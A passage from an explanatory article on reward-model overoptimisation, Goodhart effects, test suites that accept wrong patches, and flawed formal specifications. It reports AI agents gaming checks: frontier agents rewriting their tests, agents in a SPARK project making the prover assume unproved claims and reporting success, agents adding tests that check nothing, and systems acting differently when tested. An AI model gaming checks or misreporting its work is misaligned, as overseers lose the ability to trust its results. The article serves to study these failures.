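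They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model generates n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model itself to score higher on the proxy. They measured optimisation pressure as KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

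With both methods the average gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold score counts as zero, these formulas fit the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

A larger *a* means a faster gain, and a larger *b* means an earlier fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Researchers who have the gold scores can therefore sometimes forecast how an objective will behave under stronger optimisation than they have tried, at least from 6 nats to 10.

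Simple noise cannot explain the fall, because in Manheim and Garrabrant's model it slows the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The choice of formula matters for extrapolation because the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak under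 the best-of-n formula, but at 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula.

### How much margin a better proxy buys

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gold score is a²/4b, and the gain falls to zero at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 answers. A better proxy that halves b moves the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million answers.

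| Answers compared | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, b = 0.25 | Gold score, b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | −0.49 | 1.98 |

On this curve, improving the proxy increases the safety margin, and does so greatly if designers are limited by how many answers they can search. A team that compares 100 answers has a safety factor of 1.5 with the first proxy and about 240,000 with the second. The same improvement looks much smaller in nats, where the breaking point rises only fourfold. Reinforcement learning can use up a fourfold margin quickly. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps would roughly quadruple it.

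As the proxies grew, b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, so each equal reduction required multiplying the size by about the same factor. In reinforcement learning, a barely depended on proxy size, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by delaying the fall in true reward.

Small errors in the coefficients cause large errors in the margin. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 7.4 nats. If b is really 0.45, or 10% lower, the curve peaks at 11.5 nats, which is over 50% higher.

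As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the peak. Gao and colleagues also tried to fit a formula to the proxy scores, but none fitted well. Designers could pay people to judge answers chosen under light pressure and estimate a and b from their judgements. But the two proxies in the table differ by only 0.18 at ten answers, even though one breaks at about 150 and the other at 24 million. The estimate also depends on the formula holding far beyond the pressures at which people judged the answers.

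Fresh judgements during training would help more. If designers retrain the proxy at k equally spaced points and each new proxy has the same a and b, then on Gao and colleagues' assumptions the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. The peak then occurs at k times the original d. Because the distance in nats is d², ten rounds would move the peak 100 times as far in nats. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, and they had not tested how many rounds are possible before that happens.

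### More data and more accurate proxies

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced its later fall. Quadrupling the amount of data clearly helped, but going over the same data four times did not. They could not find a clean formula for the effect of data on a and b.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the best gold score that a given amount of data allows. In their mathematical model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and no method of using the data can raise the average reward by more than

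σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 1%. With 10,000 comparisons the gain can never exceed 3.3 standard deviations, and pressure beyond 5.3 nats cannot raise this limit. With a million comparisons the limit is 4.5 standard deviations, and pressure stops helping at 9.9 nats.

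For best-of-n, those two pressures correspond to about 550 and 54,000 answers. A hundred times as much data therefore supports about a hundred times as much search, but raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. If each new generation of AI searches ten times as many options, its designers would need roughly ten times as many comparisons to support that search.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about gains with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew in line with the square root of ln M, and this formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. It still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

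These tests confirm how high the true reward peaks, but the advice about how much optimisation pressure to apply comes from the theorem. The theorem does not predict the fall after the peak, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible estimate from the data. With such a proxy, the true reward levels off and stays level. Real proxies are less accurate, and the amount of data alone does not determine how much optimisation they can withstand before the true reward starts to fall.

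A reward model that is more accurate on a test set can still be worse to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as proxies to read two stories and name the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons.

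The same reversal appeared during the training of a single reasoning judge. A version with 79.2% test accuracy worked better for training than a later version with 82.3%. The experiment shows that a proxy can improve on every check its designers run and still become less able to withstand optimisation. It does not show that reasoning itself caused the difference between the two kinds of judge, because the researchers trained them by different methods.

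### Whether more capable systems reach the peak sooner

A more capable system might find a proxy's flaws with less optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimising policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. If this held generally, designers could measure a safety margin on a small model and rely on it for a larger one.

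Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern with their reasoning judges. Against a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies were still close to their best after about 460 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. With verdict-only judges, larger policies did better. Raychev and colleagues measure optimisation in training steps and Gao and colleagues measure it in KL divergence, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer who had stopped the 8-billion-parameter policy at the 4-billion-parameter policy's best step would have trained it well past its peak.

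The true score can also collapse suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, and in an Atari game. They wrote both the true reward and the proxy as formulas, so they needed no gold model. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and also by training them for longer, giving them finer control or improving their observations.

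With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. Four of those five showed what the researchers call a *phase transition*, in which behaviour changes abruptly at some level of capability and the true reward drops sharply. One was the traffic problem in which self-driving cars block a motorway ramp to raise average speed. Agents with small networks joined the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, the agents stopped on the ramp instead. Stopping is a different plan from merging, so the true reward fell without a gradual decline that could have served as a warning.

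In Gao and colleagues' curves, the gold score flattens before it falls, so someone measuring it could stop optimising in time. The curves are smooth partly because they average over many questions, and on a single question the score can drop suddenly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", but out of 100 it was one about a tornado, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. An agent that controls one motorway has no other cases to average over, so a drop like this would come without the flattening that gives warning.

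Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward usually remained positively correlated even where optimisation did harm, so checking the correlation would not reliably reveal the problem. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. One detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one 88% of the time in the pandemic simulator, but only 57% of the time in one of the traffic tasks (guessing would achieve 50%). Another scored 89% on a different traffic task and 45% on the pandemic, so designers would not know in advance which detector to trust.

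### Combining several reward models

One remedy is to train several proxies and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five proxies and compared three ways of combining their scores. The table applies all three to two invented answers. The last column subtracts half the variance of the scores from their mean, the weight that worked best in the paper's sampling experiments.

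| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Overrated by one proxy | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

An optimiser that uses the mean picks the overrated answer, while the two cautious rules reject it.

The gold model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the main proxies had only 44 million. To imitate disagreement among human judges, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, or 8.4 nats, the gold score did not fall under either of the two cautious rules, with or without the wrong labels. Using the mean did lead to a fall when labels were wrong. The breaking point for the cautious rules in these experiments was therefore at least 8.4 nats, the highest pressure tested. A peak at 16 nats, like that of the better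 proxy in the worked example, would not have shown up.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced the fall in gold score, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that uses less compute, a single reward model with three output layers. It performed about as well as three full models when scored with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

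An ensemble does not protect against mistakes that all its members share. Coste and colleagues trained their five proxies from the same starting model on the same data, and varied only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. If the data make long answers look better than they are, all five proxies will probably overrate long answers, so there will be no disagreement to restrain the optimiser.

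### Training against attacks

Another remedy is to find and correct a proxy's mistakes before the main training begins. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking language model to find these mistakes. It earns reward for answers that the target proxy scores above average and a second proxy scores very low. The researchers add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples, train a new proxy, and repeat. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

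The researchers tested the method with 8-billion-parameter proxies and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Under their stricter test, an attack succeeded if the proxy scored an answer above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy for three times its optimal duration, and only 1.3% of its answers met the same test.

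The proxy's uniform error was therefore very large, but ordinary training rarely reached the answers with the largest errors, so the safety margin depended on how the optimiser searched. Large public reward models had similar flaws. The attack succeeded against them more than 80% of the time, partly with answers that lacked punctuation or had random text in the middle.

After the repairs, reinforcement learning could continue for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, but it still appeared. Like the ensembles, the attack can miss shared errors, because it is rewarded for finding answers on which two proxies disagree and not for finding ones that both overrate. When it stops succeeding, the flaws it was built to find have become rare, but other kinds may remain. Bukharin and colleagues are also less optimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues are, and say that ensembles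 slow reward hacking without preventing it. The results are compatible if ensembles fail only beyond the range that Coste and colleagues could test.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between two proxies' disagreement about an answer and its gold score. It was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse answer, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Disagreement therefore helps detect strange answers, but penalising it mostly adds noise when an optimiser is choosing among ordinary ones.

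*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests a method that reduces the reward wherever it is uncertain. The method measures uncertainty by combining disagreement among several estimates of an action's value with disagreement among the action's raters. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and also did well in simulations of walking robots. The three raters were simulated. The 93.6% figure measures the drop in hacking incidents, not the point at which the method fails, so we can't tell from it whether a stronger optimiser would bring the incidents back.

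Singha assumes that the reward's average error is at most some amount that grows with the uncertainty. If designers knew that amount, they would have a limit on the average error wherever uncertainty was low, which is close to what a safety margin requires. But the assumption fails when every annotator is confidently wrong. For example, they may all give a robot the same high rating for cleanliness when it has hidden rubbish under a carpet.

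### When the gold score is wrong

All the experiments with a gold model measure how much one model differs from another. For the riddle about holes and water, for example, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole when it could choose from 30,000 answers. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so by the gold score heavier optimisation had produced the best answer yet, although most people would prefer the sponge.

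Raychev and colleagues found a similar sign in their stories. Their gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with those votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories. It gave high ratings to one policy trained by a verdict-only judge, even though 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. The researchers then had a different, larger model compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking. The gold model was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their preferences.

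Gao and colleagues regard this second gap, between the gold labels and what people really want, as the main limitation of their work. A safety margin for the intended goal has to allow for both gaps. An optimiser may start causing harm while the gold score is still rising.

The policies were also weak compared with current systems. Gao and colleagues' largest had 6 billion parameters and Raychev and colleagues' had 8 billion, and all of them could only write text for a fixed model to score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts reward hacking into four levels. The lowest exploits surface features such as length and flattery, and the next uses shortcuts such as invented reasoning. The third manipulates the judge, and the fourth tampers with the tools, tests or logs that provide the judge's evidence.

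A policy that only writes stories has no tests to rewrite, so these experiments cannot show how much optimisation pressure an objective withstands before a system takes the fourth route and rewrites its tests, as some frontier agents have done. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

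## What passing tests shows about an objective

Gao and colleagues could plot the point at which further optimisation lowered the true score because they had a gold model to measure it at every step. Most designers have only a record of checks that found nothing wrong. How strong that evidence is depends on how they chose the checks and how the optimiser searches afterwards.

### The rule of three

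Suppose a payroll program gets the wrong answer for a fraction p of employees. The chance that it passes all N tests on randomly chosen employees is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A program with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time. So if N independent random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

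If a payroll program makes no errors in tests on 200 randomly chosen employees, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. In a firm with 10,000 employees, the program could still pay 150 people wrongly. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/200, or 2.3%.

The rule applies only if the firm chose the program before drawing the tests. In the earlier payroll example, an optimiser picked the program because it passed them. Suppose the optimiser compared ten million programs, each wrong for a different 5% of employees. Each program has about one chance in 28,500 of passing all 200 tests, so about 350 would pass by luck. Under the rule, the firm would conclude that their failure rate was below 1.5%, when it is 5%. The rule applies again if the firm draws 200 new tests after the search has ended and nobody then uses those tests to search again.

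Coding agents show a similar effect when they revise their work to pass tests they can see. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on 449 coding tasks in which a model also wrote the visible tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 programs passed the visible tests at first, and 50 of these failed a hidden evaluation. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests, and 64 of these failed the hidden evaluation. So 22 more programs passed the visible tests, but only eight more passed both. With GPT-4o, 22 more passed the visible tests and nine more passed both. Revision increased the number of programs that passed both with each model, but it made passing the visible tests weaker evidence that a program would pass the hidden evaluation.

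### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft controls need failure rates far below 1.5%. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. To be 95% confident that it meets the requirement, they would have to run it without a failure for three times the average wait.

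Repairing each bug as it appears doesn't avoid the problem, because the rarest bugs take the longest to find. One program that Butler and Finelli discuss failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Backup versions of a program don't establish a safety margin either, because testers can't practically confirm that the versions fail independently. If they did, three separately written programs that each failed once in 1,000 inputs would all fail together once in a billion, and confirming a rate that low would take an impractical number of tests. The same doubt applies to ensembles of reward models.

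Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that testers could check thoroughly enough. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. An objective for rare decisions may not qualify, because someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the test.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-high reliability in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work and notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while accepting that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

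Suppose someone starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally plausible and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After one failure-free year, the chance of another is only 50%, and a 99% chance would require 99 failure-free years. Justifying more confidence requires knowing something else about the system, such as how it works.

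### How many tests a search needs

Software doesn't wear out, so a program is right or wrong about each input from the start. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably, whereas the optimiser chooses the inputs to an objective.

To test an objective, designers can draw an option at random and ask a trusted judge whether the objective scores it far too high. Suppose the optimiser also draws its options at random. As in the siren example, the chance of meeting a flaw among n options is roughly n times the flaw rate, so keeping that chance under 1% requires a flaw rate below 0.01/n. By the rule of three, 3/N must then be at most 0.01/n, where N is the number of clean tests, so designers need at least 300n of them.

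| Options searched | Flaw rate must be below | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

For the thousand plans, even a search of ten would require 3,000 random checks, so checking every plan once would be less work. For a search of a million options, a judge who assessed one option a minute without a break would need about 570 years. A team with 100,000 clean judgements could search only about 330 options.

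All of this assumes that the tests and the search draw from the same distribution. A directed search breaks that assumption because it moves towards high-scoring options, including badly overrated ones. For example, tests on ordinary answers would not have shown how often Bukharin and colleagues' attacker succeeded.

Test results can still be useful if designers know how much the search can raise the probability of any option. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q of options makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Its designers therefore need 300/q tests from that distribution without a failure to keep the risk below 1% per decision, or 30,000 tests when q is 0.01. A limit on KL divergence doesn't allow the same calculation, because it doesn't cap how many times more likely an option can become.

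A separate problem is that an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### How often tests accept wrong programs

Programs are easy to test in large numbers, so researchers have measured how often a test suite accepts wrong ones. EvalPlus (2023) was an early demonstration for language models. It added 80 times as many tests to standard sets of short programming exercises, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Reference solutions supplied the expected answers, and the new tests exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted.

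More recent studies often use *SWE-bench Verified*, a collection of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads an issue and the project's code, then writes a *patch*, a change meant to resolve the issue. The patch counts as successful if it passes tests that the agent cannot see.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed the benchmark, which runs only some of each project's tests. When the researchers ran all the tests, 68 of the patches failed. They also generated new inputs and compared each patch with the one the project's developers had written. On these inputs 260 patches behaved differently, which isn't necessarily an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51.

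Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches, written by 30 agents, that had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use, but the original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong patches passed. Yu and colleagues also found that a benchmark with harder tasks did not have noticeably better tests.

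Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. Wu and colleagues report that *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on incidental details of the developers' patches. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found similar faults in some of the original tests.

In older automatic repair tools, wrong patches could far outnumber correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe 1,988 patches from one such tool that all passed their tests, but only 83 were labelled "correct". They also describe Long and Rinard's analysis of two other tools. When those tools accepted an early patch that passed, searching a larger space of patches led to fewer correct repairs, because the same tests were less reliable at selecting correct patches in the wider search.

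A pass means even less if one agent writes both the program and its tests. *TensorBench* (2026) grades agents partly on tests they write themselves. It warns that a pass shows only that the program agrees with those tests and that existing behaviour still works where it is tested. Two of the seven agents in its audit sometimes added tests that checked nothing.

### Testing compared with proof

A *formal specification* states in a logical language what must be true for every input, and a program called a *verifier* checks a proof that the code satisfies it. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to produce formal specifications for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which made it possible to compare proofs with tests on realistic code. One task concerns histograms that run off the edge of the plot. Its specification requires the plot's frame to contain every point and each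 side of the frame to touch at least one point. A proof would show that the code meets these requirements for every histogram, not just the ones tried in tests.

First, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches without a specification, and 425 of the 500 passed the hidden tests. An auditor, also a language model, then tried to prove each passing patch wrong by finding a specific input on which it broke the formal specification. The auditor had the issue report, the hidden tests, the specification and a copy of the project with the patch installed.

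A program then reran the auditor's findings. A finding counted only if a new test failed with the agent's patch and passed with the *ground-truth patch*, the fix from the original project. The second condition prevented the auditor from rejecting a good patch over an invented requirement. If the audit was inconclusive, the patch kept its pass.

The audit reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues say that it overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks. The overturned patches make up 31.5% of the 425 that passed. One table in the paper lists the audit as complete, but another passage says it had not been run. That passage reports a similar rate in a related setting, where the auditor overturned 122 of 421 passing patches, or 29.0%.

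The audit reduced the success rate much more on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, from 61.2% to 17.4%. The average patch there is ten times as long, and Ma and colleagues think the hidden tests for these larger tasks cover a smaller share of the changed behaviour.

They also gave agents a specification based on the ground truth, either in a formal language or in EARS, a structured format for writing requirements in English. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Verified. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three verifiers.

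| Specification the agent received | Passed hidden tests | Passed the stricter check too | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% | 26.8 |
| Structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% | 17.8 |
| Formal | 95.1% | 94.2% | 0.9 |

Structured English looked best on the hidden tests alone, but it fell well behind the formal specifications under the stricter check, where they lost only 0.9 points.

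However, the stricter check differed between rows. In the first two, the auditor attacked the patches. In the third, the agent had to write a version of its fix in the verifier's language and prove that this version met the specification. Three language-model judges then compared it with the actual patch, and they accepted 99.3% of the patches they saw. The proof covers every input, but only for the version in the verifier's language, so the actual patch could still be wrong if the judges missed a difference. The auditor never attacked these patches, so the 0.9 points may understate how many were wrong.

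On SWE-bench Pro, formal specifications scored about 1.5 points lower under the stricter check. But agents given them passed the hidden tests slightly less often than agents given no specification, perhaps because the specification drew their attention to only part of a large change.

These measurements depend on having a ground-truth patch. Ma and colleagues used it to build the specifications, and it determined which of the audit's findings counted. Designers facing a new problem have no such patch, and agents that had to write their own specifications did no better on the hidden tests than agents without specifications.

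The ground truth can also be disputable. One issue report proposed that a threshold in a statistics routine should never exceed 1. The developers instead set it to infinity, which the hidden tests require, so an agent that did exactly what the report proposed would fail.

### Testers that search for flaws

The rule of three applies to testers who sample at random. Many good testers look for flaws deliberately and may find a rare one in a few attempts. In *property-based testing*, they state a rule, such as "total pay must equal the sum of all payslips", and a program generates inputs that might break it. In *mutation testing*, they add mistakes to a correct program and count how many their tests catch.

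Yu and colleagues combined mutation with an adversarial search. A language model wrote patches that contained a subtle mistake but passed the existing tests. Three models voted on whether each patch was wrong, and another model call wrote a test to reject it. If a correct variant failed a test, the method loosened that test. This process strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. An earlier method, UTBoost, had strengthened the tests for only 10 of the same 500, although *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a 2025 audit of SWE-bench exposed 345 wrong patches. Anyone relying on UTBoost would have thought the tests for the other 490 tasks were sound.

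A few well-chosen tests can also clarify the intended goal. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user what should happen. For example, if someone asks for the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder asks whether an element that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised how often they correctly judged AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The method can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the candidate programs share, because they won't disagree about it.

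The value of a clean result depends on how likely the tester was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose designers think there is a 50% chance that their objective has a flaw the optimiser could exploit. If the tester would find such a flaw half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 33%. If the tester would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%, and at 99% it falls to 1%.

Mutation tests estimate this detection rate only for the kinds of mistake that testers think to plant. Lahiri notes that the planted mistakes should resemble those people and AI systems really make. A strong tester can also look in the wrong places, as the flaws left in Bukharin and colleagues' repaired reward model showed.

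A clean result would justify confidence if the tester could find every flaw the optimiser could find and recognise it as a flaw. The most direct way to match the optimiser's strength is to use the optimiser as the tester. Designers could run the complete search on 300 randomly chosen problems and have people judge only the 300 winning options. If all 300 are good, then by the rule of three the chance of a bad winner is below 1% per run, with 95% confidence. This takes 300 judgements instead of 300n, and it works for a directed search because the tests use the same search.

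The guarantee covers only that optimiser, with that amount of search, on problems like those in the trial. A more capable successor would need a new set of runs. Repeating the search 300 times is feasible for best-of-n sampling but extremely expensive if each run means training a large model. It is unacceptable if a single bad winner could do irreversible harm. The judges must also be able to recognise a bad winner. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the auditor had a specification based on the correct answer and rejected 134 patches that the hidden tests had accepted.

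## Formal specifications that are proved but wrong

A machine-checked proof covers every input, but it shows only that a program meets its specification. The formal specifications that helped the agents in Ma and colleagues' work came from known solutions. Without a known solution, someone has to translate what people want into logic, and a verifier cannot check that the translation is right.

### A sorted list with nothing in it

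Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker et al., 2026) points out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. Nothing in an empty list is out of order, so the program can be proved to meet the specification for every input.

The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The count is easy to leave out, and a specification that requires only that every item in either list also appear in the other would let a program turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3.

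The proof shows that the program meets the specification, but it does not narrow the gap between the specification and the intended goal. An optimiser rewarded for proved programs may even exploit that gap, because a program that returns an empty list is much easier to prove correct than a real sorting method. Amster and colleagues describe an earlier system, AlphaVerus, that tries to write a trivial program for each specification, because a model rewarded for verified code would otherwise learn to weaken its specifications.

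Most specifications have a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the correct outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible errors with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. Positions start at zero, and the program should return −1 if the number is missing.

| Error | In the example | Consequence |
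|---|---|---|
| Precondition too weak | It accepts unsorted lists | A correct program that relies on the order fails verification |
| Precondition too strict | It rejects lists with repeated numbers, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof does not cover those lists |
| Postcondition too weak | It accepts any position that holds the number, such as 3 instead of 1 for the number 20 | A wrong program can pass |
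| Postcondition too strict | It does not allow −1 | A correct program fails verification |

Specification errors that make a correct program fail verification waste time, but people notice them because the proof fails. The dangerous errors are preconditions that leave out real inputs and postconditions that accept wrong outputs, because the proof still succeeds and nobody has a reason to look further.

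### Verified software with real faults

Researchers found such gaps in verified software before AI agents wrote any of it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems for coordinating several computers, all of which their developers had proved correct. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found no errors in the protocols that the developers had verified, but the proofs had assumed that these other parts were correct.

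AI agents have made verified software much faster to produce. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote encryption and secure-messaging software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The prover confirmed all 49,280 *proof obligations*, the individual claims that make up a proof. One component took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer took roughly six weeks to build something similar by hand.

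That component, which implements the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, contained a serious mistake. It encoded messages with two bits per number, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code met every proof obligation, and the smallest version also passed its tests. The error appeared only when the larger versions failed *known-answer tests*, which compare a program's output with published correct results.

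For FrodoKEM, the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list. Nobody had attempted to prove that the encryption was correct. The agents proved only the absence of run-time errors for most of the collection, although they proved some simpler components functionally correct.

In another case, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the keys of a secure connection, and again no proof obligation covered the mistake. The initial handshake succeeded because it did not depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

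The agents also found ways around the prover. When one could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, agents marked sections of code as exempt from proof. Some code legitimately needs exemptions, so he could not ban them and relied instead on written instructions and human review.

### How often models write faithful specifications

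Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 programming-contest problems and asked them to write specifications instead of programs. They converted each specification into a program that accepts or rejects particular inputs and outputs, then tested it on the contest's official cases and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code. The faulty specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones.

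The true rates of faithful specification are probably lower, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that measured success fell steadily as they added more varied tests, and that the hacks exposed errors the official tests missed. A language model asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the failures the tests caught.

People's requests can also be ambiguous or contradictory. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes an online shop that offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more and also requires that adding items never lower the total charge. A $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 order costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. Three language models identified the conflict, and each wrote a program that broke one of the rules. Each model also wrote between 134 and 745 tests for its program, and every program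 passed them.

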